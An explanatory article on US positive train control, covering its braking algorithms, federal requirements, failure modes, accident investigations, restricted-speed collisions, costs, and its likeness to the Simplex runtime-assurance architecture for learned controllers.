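An early penalty brake also affects other trains. The offset can be so large that the warning comes before a careful engineer would normally start to brake. Engineers then have to slow down earlier than necessary to avoid it, and the trains behind them have to slow as well. A train that slows to 50 mph 300 m before the Frankford curve, instead of at the curve, loses about five seconds, and one that stops unnecessarily loses far more time. Pate and colleagues wrote that early experience pointed to a significant effect on track capacity, and that freight crews had received unwanted brake applications on steep grades while handling their trains normally.

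In *I-ETMS™ Positive Train Control Passenger Braking Algorithm Enhancement*, Dasher, Anaya and Morrison (2023) tested four ways to reduce the problem and compared each one with their own baseline algorithm.

The simplest change let a train creep up to a target at low speed without triggering the brakes. In the simulations, it let trains get closer to the target while keeping overruns below 0.1%. A second change set the brake rates separately for each railroad's fleet. It raised the share of trains that stopped short of the target from 98.18% to 99.96%, but it also raised the share that stopped much too early by about nine percentage points. A third change, which adjusted the prediction for short trains, reduced overruns but had a similar drawback.

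The fourth was an adaptive algorithm, which measures how well the brakes worked earlier in the trip and uses the result to predict the next stop. It made overruns rarer, and in the earlier freight research it was the most effective of the methods that Pate and colleagues compared for estimating brake force. But a train may brake differently on another slope in the rain than it did an hour ago. After good braking, the algorithm will shorten its margin, possibly just before conditions get worse. Dasher and colleagues wanted a more detailed risk analysis before any railroad used it.

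### What the rule requires

Section 236.1005 of the federal railroad regulations requires a PTC system to "reliably and functionally prevent" the four kinds of accident described earlier (eCFR, *Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair*).

The speed rule covers civil restrictions, temporary restrictions and switches. Unlike the emergency orders, it has no 20 mph threshold, so a curve reached through several small speed reductions gets the same protection as the curve at Frankford Junction.

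The railroad can choose the technology, and for some hazards the rule doesn't require a complete stop. Where signals protect a misaligned switch, for example, PTC may let the train continue at restricted speed, a low speed at which the engineer must be able to stop for anything in view. A later section covers what can go wrong at restricted speed.

PTC must also give a warning or brake the train when a movable bridge ahead is out of position or a connected hazard detector raises an alarm. If the track has no broken-rail detection, PTC must limit passenger trains to 59 mph and freight trains to 49 mph.

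### Vital and non-vital systems

On railways, "vital" describes equipment designed to fail safely. If a wire breaks in a vital signal circuit, the signal shows stop. A non-vital system might fail and leave a train unprotected without anyone noticing. An overlay is a system that a railroad adds to its existing signals and operating rules, which stay in force.

A railroad can have PTC certified as a vital overlay, a non-vital overlay, a stand-alone system or a mix of these. A non-vital overlay must carry out the four functions reliably, and the railroad must show that the overlay reduces the risk of PTC-preventable accidents by at least 80%.

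This 80% is a different measure from the 99.5% braking objective. The braking objective covers only whether the train stops in time when PTC is working. The risk test must also include times when PTC is not working or has the wrong information.

The lower standard makes some sense for a backup, because the signals still work and the engineer is still driving, so an accident requires the engineer and the overlay to fail at the same time. The standard would be harder to defend if engineers came to depend on PTC to remind them of limits, because they would then be most likely to miss a slowdown when the system had failed without warning. The rule requires a fail-safe design on lines with trains running above 90 mph, as on much of the Northeast Corridor.

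### When PTC fails

If PTC fails to start before a train leaves, the crew can try again. If it still doesn't work, the train is not allowed to run on track where the law requires PTC. The Federal Railroad Administration allowed exceptions until the end of 2022 while railroads dealt with early faults.

If PTC fails during a trip, eCFR's *PTC system use and failures* (section 236.1029) lets the train continue at a reduced speed, because stopping every affected train where it stands would block the line and create other risks. The speed limit depends on what protection remains. It is higher on track with block signals, which show whether the next section is clear, than on track without signals.

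| Remaining protection | Train | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cab signals with ATC | Any | 79 mph |
| Block signals | Passenger | 59 mph |
| Block signals | Freight | 49 mph |
| Block signals | Freight carrying materials that are poisonous to inhale | 40 mph |
| No block signals | Any | 40 mph, or 30 mph with those materials |

The crew must report the failure as soon as it is safe and practicable. If the fault is in the locomotive's equipment, the train may go no farther than the next designated place for repair or exchange. Where PTC is the only way to send the crew instructions, the train must run at restricted speed until the railroad has reserved the track ahead for it. A railroad can use a different procedure if the Federal Railroad Administration agrees it is at least as safe.

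These limits would keep a train upright at Frankford Junction, where the overturning speed is 98 mph, if the engineer obeyed them. But with PTC out of service, there may be nothing on board to enforce them, although ATC still gives some protection where it exists. On a line with only block signals, a passenger engineer has to remember both the 59 mph cap and the lower limits at curves, much as Bostian had to remember his. The cap reduces the harm a lapse can do, but only if the engineer follows it.

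### What the engineer can override

While PTC is working, the engineer chooses the train's speed as long as it stays below the braking curve. He can brake earlier or harder than the system would, but he cannot keep going too fast by acknowledging the warning. In the ACSES algorithm, the decision to brake depends only on the targets, the track, the type of train, and its position and speed, so the engineer can avoid the penalty brake only by slowing down.

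A person may switch PTC off during a trip with authorization, for instance after a fault. The regulations call this cutting out. An engineer or conductor who disables PTC without permission, or gets around a brake application, can face a civil penalty or disqualification. PTC is a hard limit while it is active, but the protection against turning it off depends partly on these legal penalties. The regulations also require the locomotive's event recorder to log every PTC warning and brake application, and whether the system was active, cut out or failed.

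## What has positive train control prevented, and at what cost?

US railroads finished installing PTC on the lines that require it in December 2020, twelve years after Congress ordered it and long after the NTSB first recommended it. The NTSB has said that PTC could have prevented more than 150 train crashes since 1969, according to Fortune (2023), or roughly three a year nationwide.

### The mandate and its deadlines

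On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train whose engineer had been texting ran past a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a Union Pacific freight train. The collision killed 25 people and injured 102 passengers, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026), a background paper on the American system.

Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act the next month. It required PTC on main lines with regular intercity or commuter passenger trains, and on the largest freight railroads' main lines that carried at least five million gross tons of traffic a year and also carried materials that are poisonous to inhale.

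The act gave railroads until the end of 2015. In October 2015, five months after the Philadelphia derailment, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and gave railroads that had made enough progress by then until the end of 2020. PTC was running on all 57,536 required route miles two days before the final deadline, according to the Federal Railroad Administration. Those miles make up just over 41% of the national network, and most of the rest is freight track that the act does not cover.

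Industry lobbying cannot account for all of the crashes in the NTSB's count, though The Independent blames it for delaying PTC by decades and causing hundreds of preventable deaths. Railroads did press for the 2015 extension, but the count goes back to 1969, when no railroad could have bought a system that used satellite positioning and an onboard map. Older equipment such as ATC could have prevented some of the crashes.

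### DuPont, 2017

On 18 December 2017, during the extension, an Amtrak train made its first run on a new route south of Seattle called the Point Defiance Bypass. It entered a curve with a 30 mph limit at about 78 mph and derailed on an overpass at DuPont, Washington. The locomotive and four cars fell onto a motorway and struck eight vehicles. Three of the 77 passengers died, and 65 other people on the train and the road were injured, according to METRO Magazine.

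The line had PTC equipment, but it was not yet operating. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, PTC would have warned the engineer before the curve and braked the train if he did not slow down (Fortune, 2018).

Without positive train control, the engineer had only signs and advice. A supervisor said he had told the engineer to "remember that curve", according to Trains, but the engineer missed two warning signs in the last two miles. An alarm had distracted him. It sounded because the train was 3 mph over the 79 mph limit on the approach. The cab equipment did not warn him that the limit was about to fall by 49 mph, and by the time he understood the alarm, he no longer had room to slow for the curve.

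That drop far exceeded the 20 mph threshold in the survey Congress ordered after the Philadelphia derailment. But railroads had to complete the survey by March 2016, and the bypass was not substantially complete until February 2017.

According to a passage quoted by WSDOT, the state transport department, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the local transit authority's failure "to provide an effective mitigation for the hazardous curve" when PTC was not in place. The finding also mentioned the engineer's inadequate training on the route and the new equipment. This time the board listed the missing protection first, as Dinh-Zarr had wanted for Train 188.

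Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said DuPont was the third overspeed derailment of a passenger train that the board had investigated since 2013, and that PTC could have prevented all three. The three derailments, including the earlier ones at Spuyten Duyvil and Frankford Junction, killed 15 people. Only DuPont happened after the original 2015 deadline, so it is the only one Congress might have prevented by refusing the extension.

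### A near-collision in Canada

Canada has no comparable requirement, and its crews still depend on seeing and obeying signals. On 14 March 2024, a GO Transit commuter train left Aldershot station in Burlington, Ontario, passed a stop signal, and forced its way through a switch onto a track where another GO train was approaching at 54 mph. The crews stopped the trains about 549 feet apart, a distance the second train would have covered in about seven seconds at that speed. More than 400 passengers were on board.

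The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Rail transportation safety investigation report R24T0064* says that rain had leaked into the cab before departure, and the engineer had to mop it off the controls. As the train pulled out, he was adjusting his seat and the windshield wipers. The conductor was reading a tablet and looked up for the first time since boarding when he heard the wheels force the switch. The two men had discussed the restrictions farther along the route but not the signal in front of them.

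They also had reason to expect a clear signal. They had worked this trip together daily for about a month, and the other train had normally gone by before they left. That day it was five minutes late, its only reported delay in a month. Like Bostian, they probably acted on a belief about their situation that was usually correct.

A second person in the cab, which US regulators had used as a stopgap after Spuyten Duyvil, did not help at Aldershot because both men missed the signal. The crew of the other train prevented a collision when they saw the danger and a trainee, on his third day at the controls, applied the emergency brake. PTC would have stopped the first train before it reached the switch.

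The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Near-collision between commuter trains in Burlington, Ontario, highlights need for physical defences* (2026) reports eight collisions or near-collisions since 2023 in which crews did not follow signals. The board has made three recommendations for automatic protection since 2000. Canada's transport ministry plans to propose regulations in 2026 or 2027, but the board rates the ministry's response as unsatisfactory and thinks a meaningful reduction in risk is unlikely before 2030. The two largest Canadian railways already use PTC on their high-hazard routes in the United States.

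### How railroads count a prevented accident

Railroads must report every quarter on how PTC has performed. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Quarterly Report of PTC System Performance*, the form they use, defines five kinds of event:

| Event | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Initialisation failure | PTC does not start on a train before it enters PTC track |
| Cut-out | PTC shuts down during a trip, or a person with authorization turns it off |
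| Malfunction | Part of the system does not do what the rules or the railroad's safety plan require |
| Enforcement | PTC intervenes to slow or stop the train |
| Prevented accident | It is "reasonable to assume" that PTC prevented an accident or incident |

The last category depends on the railroad's judgment about what the engineer would have done next. Suppose PTC had been working on Train 188 and had braked it at about 85 mph. The railroad would have had a record of an engineer going 5 mph over the limit on straight track, more than half a minute before the curve. He might have forgotten the curve, or he might have been about to brake. Nobody would have known that PTC had saved eight lives, so a manager could reasonably have reported an enforcement but no prevented accident.

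Enforcements are easier to count, but many of them probably prevent nothing. The algorithms brake so early that an engineer who meant to brake a few seconds later could trigger the system without being in danger.

The reports also omit some of the benefit. If PTC sounds a warning and the engineer remembers the curve and brakes, there is no enforcement to report. This may be the most common way PTC prevents accidents. But engineers who trust PTC may pay less attention to limits, and PTC would then be credited with correcting lapses it had helped cause.

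The totals are also hard to compare over time. Railroads using two of the approved types of PTC did not have to report enforcements until January 2023. One sheet of the form also gives prevented accidents their own code, while another combines them with enforcements. Quarterly reporting does let the regulator find track segments where failures are rising, which the Federal Railroad Administration's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024) gives as a reason for keeping the quarterly schedule.

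### What the accident record can tell us

General accident rates don't isolate the effect of PTC. The US train accident rate fell by 14% in 2025, according to the Association of American Railroads' *FRA Data Confirm Freight Rail Achieved Record Safety Performance in 2025* (2026). But accidents caused by equipment and track also fell to record lows, and PTC does not prevent most of those. The Mineta Transportation Institute reports a 31% fall since 2005, but PTC was not complete until 2020.

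A better test is whether the four kinds of accident that PTC targets still happen where it is working. The Federal Railroad Administration's 2022 guide lists some that do. Trains have hit other trains from behind at restricted speed, derailed on misaligned switches, and come close to workers who were outside their protected zone. The guide describes overspeed derailment only as a possibility, which arises when a turnout's speed limit is lower than the 15 or 20 mph cap that PTC enforces at restricted speed. It gives no example of a train entering a curve at high speed with PTC active. The guide is not a complete list of accidents, but its examples are what one would expect if PTC handles fixed speed limits well and has more trouble with hazards it cannot locate.

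PTC also has no effect on many serious derailments. In September 2021, nine months after the final deadline, Amtrak's Empire Builder derailed at Joplin, Montana, killing three people and injuring 49. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025) report that the NTSB partly blamed worn rail and other track defects, which it thought an inspector had probably missed because of his workload.

The strongest evidence for PTC comes from individual accidents. At Frankford Junction, investigators knew the train's speed, the distance to the curve and the speed at which the train would tip over, so they could work out what PTC would have done. Such an analysis is more convincing than a fall in the national accident rate, which has many other possible causes, but it doesn't show how many lives PTC saves per year.

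### When the backstop is absent

In 2023, PTC failed to start on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains, or about three trains a day, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's proposed rule *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024). These failures cause delays, but they are less dangerous than failures during a trip, because a train is generally not allowed to leave if its PTC does not start.

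The agency also knew of eight outages that year that each stopped PTC from starting on several trains. One failed server can remove the protection from a whole railroad, whereas an engineer's lapse usually affects one train.

On 5 December 2025, the central PTC servers of two railroads in Florida, the passenger railroad Brightline and the Florida East Coast Railway, went down. Both asked the Federal Railroad Administration for permission to keep running without PTC and received it the same day. The permission lasted until just before midnight on 8 December and came with speed limits and other restrictions, according to the agency's *Brightline Trains Florida's and Florida East Coast Railway's Requests to Operate* (2025).

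Railroads sometimes turn PTC off for maintenance. In February 2026, for example, Chicago's commuter railroad asked for two outages to work on its network and replace firewall hardware, according to a notice from the Federal Railroad Administration (2026).

The regulator reported no accidents connected with planned outages from 2022 to early 2024. This is weak evidence of safety, because the regulator estimates that only about 5,200 trains a year run during such outages. If one in every 100,000 trips without PTC led to an accident that PTC would have prevented, the chance of seeing one in two years would be only about one in ten.

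The 2024 proposal would let trains run for 24 hours after a system-wide failure, under the same speed limits as when PTC fails during a trip. After that, they would have to stay at restricted speed, which is 20 mph or less. Two commuter railroads said their recent outages had lasted about two hours, so 24 hours would normally be enough. Rail unions accepted the aim but worried that the extra flexibility could reduce safety or delay repairs. The 24-hour limit partly addresses these concerns, because the restricted speed that follows would give railroads a strong reason to fix the fault quickly.

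Even when PTC is running, it can be unable to stop the train. In 2021, federal inspectors found that on some locomotives, mostly older ones with mechanical brake controls, a crew member could prevent PTC from applying the brakes. During a test that May, a federal specialist watched an engineer do this on a freight train that was over its speed limit, and the train kept going without PTC braking it. Two more tests, one on another type of PTC, confirmed the problem. In *Positive Train Control Interface Design Issue With Locomotive and Cab Car Braking* (2021), the Federal Railroad Administration told railroads to remind crews of the penalties for interfering with PTC, check every locomotive design and plan corrections.

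The fault was in the connection between the PTC computer and the brakes. The computer could calculate the braking curve correctly and send a brake command, but the engineer could stop the command from taking effect. PTC was therefore not a hard envelope on those locomotives, because the controller, in this case the engineer, could overrule it. Finding such a fault requires testing the whole path from sensor to brake on each kind of locomotive, since testing the software alone would miss it.

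### Was it worth the money?

In its analysis for the 2010 PTC rule, the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that the system would cost about twenty times the value of its safety benefits over 20 years. To make this kind of estimate, analysts predict how many deaths, injuries and damaged trains a measure will prevent, give each a monetary value, and compare the total with the cost of equipment and maintenance. Congress had already ordered the system, so the estimate could not stop it.

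Critics of the mandate can reasonably argue that the same money would have saved more lives elsewhere, for instance at road crossings or through better track inspection. Such spending might prevent accidents like the derailment at Joplin.

Supporters have two main replies. The first is that the estimate undercounts avoided deaths. An average based on past accidents can miss a rare disaster, such as a collision that releases poisonous gas in a city, and the act covered lines that carry such materials. A single accident can also cost far more than average. Amtrak agreed to pay $265 million to the victims of Train 188. But the estimated benefits were so far below the cost that the undercount would have to be very large to make up the difference.

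The other reply is that PTC has benefits besides safety. For example, more precise information about where trains are could help railroads use their tracks better. In early use, however, cautious braking algorithms slowed trains and reduced capacity, so the net effect on operations could be a further cost. *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study* (Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues, 2026) presents ways to measure how much PTC disrupts operations when it slows or stops trains unnecessarily.

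Even the running costs are uncertain. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed all 29 commuter railroads about them. GAO's *Commuter Rail* (2024) reports that most of the 26 that replied had trouble separating PTC costs from other costs, because staff did not record their PTC work separately.

Outages add another cost. The regulator valued being able to keep trains running during planned outages at about $8.6 million a year. Nearly all of that comes from three passenger outages a year, each lasting several days. The passenger figure assumes 200 people per train and an average fare of $11. The estimate leaves out losses to passengers who would be late or stranded, and it does not subtract all the costs of running the trains.

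All of these figures concern a national system, but a railroad can protect a single dangerous curve without one. The settlement for Train 188 was more than 6,000 times the hardware cost that Morris's source gave for the northbound ATC code change. Amtrak could have made that change years before the derailment, whatever the outcome of the argument over PTC. The change could not have replaced PTC, because it does not protect track workers or enforce temporary speed limits.

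## What happens on railways when the safe speed is not a fixed number?

The limit at Frankford Junction was easy to enforce because it depended on the shape of the track, which stays the same. Other limits are harder to enforce. Some depend on how far ahead the engineer can see, so they change as the train moves. Others last only days or months, and someone has to enter them into the system correctly.

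### Restricted speed

Restricted speed lets a train stop within half the distance the engineer can see, and never exceeds 20 mph, or 15 mph on some railroads. The engineer must be able to stop short of another train, a parked car, track workers, a misaligned switch or any other obstruction. The rule uses half the visible distance so that two trains approaching each other under it each have half of the visible track to stop in.

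Running at restricted speed is common on virtually every mile of track with automatic block signals, and in terminals and yards, according to *Restricted Speed Enforcement for Positive Train Control Systems* (Liu, Holt and Zhang, 2024). A block normally holds one train at a time, but railroads let a second train in at restricted speed so that traffic can close up near a yard or junction, or so that a waiting train does not block a road crossing.

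PTC enforces the 20 mph cap but not the rest of the rule. It does not measure how far the engineer can see. It also depends on the signal system to detect other trains, and the signals show only that a block is occupied, not where in the block the other train is.

Some PTC systems also have a Restricted Mode, which crews use when picking up or dropping off cars. In this mode, PTC does not detect standing equipment or misaligned switches. It also does not stop the train before a red signal, as *Trains* reported after a collision at Carey, Ohio, in 2019.

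The crew at Carey had put PTC into Restricted Mode to leave 30 empty cars, as the railroad's instructions required. The engineer then continued along the main track without taking PTC out of that mode. About two miles later, the train passed a red signal and hit the side of a train carrying sand. According to ISHN's *Two train engineers injured tested for drugs and alcohol in collision*, early data showed that the engineer's train had never exceeded 20 mph. The NTSB found that alcohol had impaired the engineer, and that the design of PTC had contributed by allowing the train to continue in Restricted Mode on a main track.

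### The seven collisions

In September 2026, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* listed seven recent collisions in which crews appeared to have disobeyed restricted speed rules or related signal indications.

| Date | Speed at collision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2024 | 12 mph | Freight train hit a helper train; no derailment |
| 2 March 2024 | 13 mph | Moving train hit a standing train; a third train hit the derailed cars |
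| 6 December 2024 | 20 mph | 18 freight cars derailed |
| 23 December 2024 | 30 mph | Four locomotives and four freight cars derailed |
| 19 December 2025 | 17 mph | Passenger train derailed; passengers and crew injured |
| 30 January 2026 | 27 mph | Moving freight train hit a standing one |
| 18 May 2026 | 13 mph | Six freight cars derailed |

Five of the seven trains were at or below the 20 mph cap when they collided, though some may have been going faster before they braked. The findings are preliminary, and the advisory does not explain why two trains were above the cap.

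The regulator's main concern is that some crews treat the speed PTC enforces as the whole rule. It also names distraction, poor train handling and failure to slow when visibility gets worse. Railroads must test whether their crews follow operating rules, and the regulator thinks too few of these tests check whether a crew could have stopped within half its range of vision.

The advisory recommends that railroads:

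- review the seven collisions, and any similar ones of their own, with their crews
- assess their training, and use scenarios that show how visibility, slope, curves and the weight of the train affect stopping distance
- make clear that PTC does not reduce the crew's responsibility to choose a safe speed
- test more trains at restricted speed, especially trains following others into occupied blocks, and check data recorders and video where practicable
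- remind everyone in the cab to keep a lookout, avoid distractions, and slow down or stop when they are unsure what is ahead.

All five recommendations concern what people do, and none would make PTC stop a train that is going too fast for the visibility. The regulator had already issued an advisory on restricted speed in 2012, and it published *Safety Bulletin 2026-01; Movement at Restricted Speed* (2026) earlier in the same year as the recommendations. Reminders may help, but the repetition suggests they have not been enough.

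### Why 20 mph can be too fast

The braking formula used for curves also works here. For a complete stop, the target speed is zero, so a train that slows at a steady rate b can stop within a distance d from a speed of

v = √(2bd)

The advisory gives the example of an engineer who can see 20 car lengths of clear track and must therefore be able to stop within 10. If each car is 60 feet long, the train has about 183 m to stop. With an illustrative freight deceleration of 0.15 m/s², the highest permitted speed is √(2 × 0.15 × 183), which is about 7.4 m/s, or 17 mph. If the engineer can see only half as far, the highest permitted speed is about 12 mph. In both cases, a train traveling at the 20 mph cap could not stop within the required distance.

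The last column below allows five seconds for the engineer to react and the brakes to take effect.

| Clear track visible | Distance allowed for stopping | Highest speed, immediate braking | Highest speed, five-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 car lengths | 366 m | 20 mph (the cap) | 20 mph (the cap) |
| 20 car lengths | 183 m | 17 mph | 15 mph |
| 10 car lengths | 91 m | 12 mph | 10 mph |
| 8 car lengths | 73 m | 10 mph | 9 mph |

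A train at 20 mph would need about 270 m to stop at this deceleration, even with no delay. If the engineer first saw a standing train 20 car lengths away, he would have broken the rule but could still stop about 100 m short of the other train. If he first saw it 10 car lengths away, he would hit it at about 11 mph.

The 8-car row corresponds to the second collision on the regulator's list, which happened near Easton, Pennsylvania. The NTSB's *Norfolk Southern Railway Multitrain Collision and Derailment* (2025) describes a freight train following another into the same block on a curved track beside the Lehigh River. High ground and vegetation blocked the view. The following train's engineer knew there was a train ahead but assumed it was still moving, and he first saw it from about eight car lengths away. His train hit it at 13 mph.

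He had braked mainly with the locomotive brakes, which had little effect in the last 17 seconds. At 13 mph, a train covers about 100 m in that time. Steady braking at 0.15 m/s² would have stopped it in about 113 m, so he might have avoided the collision by braking at that rate as soon as he saw the other train. The safe speed therefore also depended on which brakes he would use and how soon.

Just over a minute later, a third train coming the other way hit the derailed cars at about 22 mph, and two of its locomotives ended up partly in the river. Four crew members had minor injuries. The NTSB attributed the collision to the engineer's failure to follow the restricted speed rule, and listed the lack of adequate safeguards, including the limits of current PTC systems, as a contributing factor. It called judging restricted speed "an inherently risky process".

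One possible response is to lower the speed cap. At 5 mph, the same train could stop in about one car length, so the engineer would need to see only two car lengths ahead. But the train would take 24 minutes to cover two miles, instead of six at 20 mph. Railroads let trains share blocks partly to reduce congestion, and a cap set for the worst visibility would defeat much of that purpose.

A better response is to measure the position of the last car of the train ahead and send it to PTC. PTC could then treat that position as a stop target and calculate a braking curve, so visibility would matter much less. The NTSB recommended in 2023 that the industry develop ways to locate the end of a train and send its position to other trains, according to FreightWaves' *NTSB urges rail industry to take positive train control to the next*. Such a system would not protect a train from a fallen tree or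 from a parked car with no transmitter.

Some of the obstacles that trains approach at restricted speed are in known places. In January 2017, a Long Island Rail Road train ran into the end of the track at Atlantic Terminal in New York, injuring 108 people. Because the end of a track doesn't move, PTC could treat it as a stop target with existing technology. Liu and colleagues estimated that doing this at passenger terminals would bring safety benefits worth 1.7 to 3.1 times its cost over 20 years, depending on the assumptions. That is a much better return than the regulator expected from PTC as a whole, probably because the terminals could use equipment that railroads had already bought.

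### Limits that someone has to enter

A temporary speed restriction is a fixed number while it lasts, so PTC can enforce it as well as it enforces the speed limit on a curve. But the railroad has to send the right number to the right trains for the right piece of track. Work zones have the same weakness, because a worker can request protection on the wrong track.

Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) investigated a case in which correctly entered speed restrictions disappeared. The Cambrian Coast line in Wales uses a European system that sends speed limits and permission to proceed by radio to a display in the cab, and brakes the train if the driver goes too fast. The line has no trackside signals or signs for temporary restrictions. In October 2017, it had seven temporary speed restrictions, all near level crossings, to give people enough time to see a train and cross safely.

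RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) reconstructs what probably happened:

1. Late on 19 October, the computer that sent instructions to trains restarted itself. This happened 10 to 12 times a year.
2. The restart erased the temporary restrictions from that computer's memory, so a second computer had to send them again.
3. Part of the second computer's software had failed, probably because of a corrupted database, and it did not send them.
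4. The same part of the software was supposed to update the signallers' screen. The screen continued to show the restrictions from before the restart, marked with green flags as if they were in force.
5. The screen matched the signallers' printed list, and they let trains run again.

Four trains used the line the next morning. The first three drivers reported nothing wrong. The fourth went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h and then reported a fault with his display. Nobody was hurt, but at that speed anyone at the crossing would have had less than 40% of the intended time to see the train and get out of the way.

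The supplier had relied on signallers to catch a failed upload by checking the screen. But one software failure could both stop the upload and leave the old restrictions on the screen, so the check was not independent.

The supplier had removed this weakness from a related system in France by storing temporary restrictions in memory that survives a restart. It could have made the same change in Wales, but thought the signallers' check was enough.

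A correct limit can also fail to reach the people who need it. In January 2025, trains exceeded temporary limits covering a wide area of south Wales. *Overspeeds in blanket speed restrictions, south Wales, 27 January 2025* (2025) called for more reliable ways to get such limits to drivers and signallers, including automatic radio broadcasts.

American engineers describe similar problems. For *Positive Train Control (PTC) Study*, Hooey, Marfise and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 railroad employees who had reported PTC-related close calls to a confidential system run by NASA. Thirty said that PTC had failed to enforce a known restriction, or made a similar error, at least once in the previous three months. Eight said that the restrictions in PTC had not matched their paperwork on the day of the close call. Some described restrictions that belonged to a neighbouring track, or "phantom" restrictions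 that appeared in no document.

The interviews show that several kinds of data error occur in practice, but these figures do not measure how common the errors are across the network. Everyone in the study had reported a problem with PTC, and more than half of the people eligible declined to take part or did not return the call. Most participants worked for passenger railroads, and none worked for the largest freight railroads. In some PTC systems, crews cannot view the restrictions before departure, so they discover an error only when they reach the affected location.

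### Do crews treat the cap as the rule?

The Federal Railroad Administration cites accident investigations and field observations for its claim about overreliance, but its advisory gives no figures for how often overreliance happens. The Easton collision, the best documented of the seven, gives the claim only limited support. A crew that treated the cap as the rule would probably have run close to 20 mph, but that train was going 13 mph. The engineer's mistake was to assume that the train ahead was still moving.

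Crews were also misjudging restricted speed before PTC was widely used. In April 2011, a coal train ran into a standing maintenance train at Red Oak, Iowa, killing both crew members on the coal train. Liu and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of restricted speed accidents between 2000 and 2016, although the overall train accident rate fell substantially. Railroads did not finish installing PTC until 2020, so reliance on it cannot explain most of those accidents. Such reliance could still have made the problem worse since then.

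In the NASA interviews, 37 of the 40 participants said they did not tend to rely on PTC to handle their trains. Twenty-six said PTC had changed how they drove, and 23 of those said they drove more cautiously, for instance by braking earlier. This seems to count against the regulator's claim. But 35 of the 40 used ACSES, which brakes early, and engineers may have slowed down mainly to avoid penalty brakes. That caution wouldn't necessarily help them judge how far they can see on a curve.

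People may also rely on a system without noticing it. Two participants in the same study said they had been counting on PTC to alert them to a temporary speed restriction. It did not, because the railroad had scheduled a PTC outage there. The outage was listed in their bulletins, and the crew had discussed it before the trip. Hooey and colleagues also note that analysts who handle close-call reports had recently seen more cases in which PTC was off and the engineer forgot that a lower maximum speed applied.

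The three drivers in Wales who reported nothing are further evidence. They are a small sample, but their behavior is better evidence than engineers' descriptions of themselves in an interview. The rules required the drivers to read about temporary restrictions in a weekly notice and to report any that were missing from the display. The restriction that the fourth train exceeded had been in place since 2014, so it should have been familiar. RAIB thought that staff's reliance on the displayed speed might override their memory of the notices.

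Overreliance therefore seems real, though nobody has measured how common it is. A study could compare how crews approach the same places at restricted speed with PTC on and off, using data recorders and video to estimate how far they could see.

Even if engineers rely on PTC, it may still prevent far more accidents than it causes. *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress* credits it with helping to reduce the most catastrophic kinds. Suppose an engineer without PTC forgets to slow for a curve once in 10,000 approaches, and PTC fails to act once in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both happen together once in 10 million approaches. If reliance on PTC makes the engineer forget ten times as often, both happen together once in a million approaches, which is still 100 times less often than the engineer would forget to slow without PTC.

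The argument is much weaker at restricted speed. PTC does not correct an engineer who is going 17 mph when he should be going 12, so if reliance on PTC makes that mistake twice as common, PTC will not stop the additional ones. The cap still helps by preventing faster collisions, which are more destructive because a train at 40 mph has four times the energy it has at 20. Whether PTC makes restricted speed safer overall depends on how many fast collisions the cap prevents and how many slow ones reliance adds, and the seven cases in the advisory are too few to settle that.

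## How is a hard envelope built around a learned controller?

Whether PTC brakes a train does not depend on who or what is driving, so it would brake a train driven by a neural network at the same place as one driven by Bostian. Researchers use the same idea to guard trained controllers on robots, and a version of it already protects human pilots in fighter aircraft.

A neural network calculates its output from its inputs through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the numbers in these calculations until the output scores well on examples or in simulated trials. The trained network may drive well, but it usually contains no identifiable rule, such as "slow to 50 mph at the curve", that an inspector could check.

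### Why testing and proof fall short

Testing can find common failures, but finding rare ones takes a very large number of trials. A controller that fails once in 10,000 trips has about a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trips without a failure. As a rule of thumb, n trips without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that a controller fails less than once in 100 million trips would take about 300 million trips without a failure, and retraining the network would mean starting the tests again.

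The test trips also have to resemble the later ones. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues describe several conditions in which networks go wrong in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), including unfamiliar objects, small changes an attacker makes to the input, and software that delivers an answer too late. Good test results for the network alone are not enough either, because errors can arise where it connects to sensors, planning software and motors, as Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026).

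A mathematical proof could cover every situation, but the number of situations grows quickly with the number of variables that describe the system. If a proof has to check 100 values of each variable, a train described by its distance and speed has 10,000 combinations, and a system with six variables has a trillion. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu point out in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) that most of this work is wasted, because a system visits only a tiny part of its possible states. In their simplified example, checking the states along one path would take about 100 points, however many variables there were.

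A proof also requires an exact statement of what to prove, which is hard to write for a network that takes camera images as input. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), methods for verifying new kinds of controller have historically arrived years or decades after the controllers.

Runtime assurance lets designers use a learned controller before they can verify it. A simple, trusted monitor watches the untrusted controller and replaces or corrects its commands when necessary. Designers then need to prove properties only of the monitor and its response, which can be far simpler than the network.

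### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which researchers originally proposed for trying out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. Each of its three parts has a counterpart in PTC.

| Part | What it does | In PTC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted controller | Chooses the commands in normal operation | The engineer |
| Monitor | Checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the system safe | The onboard computer, with its braking curve |
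| Fallback controller | Takes over when the monitor intervenes | The penalty brake |

The fallback controller can be much worse at the job than the untrusted one. A penalty brake cannot run a train to a timetable, but its effect is simple enough to predict. On a railway the fallback can be crude because a stopped train is usually safe. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback has to keep it flying.

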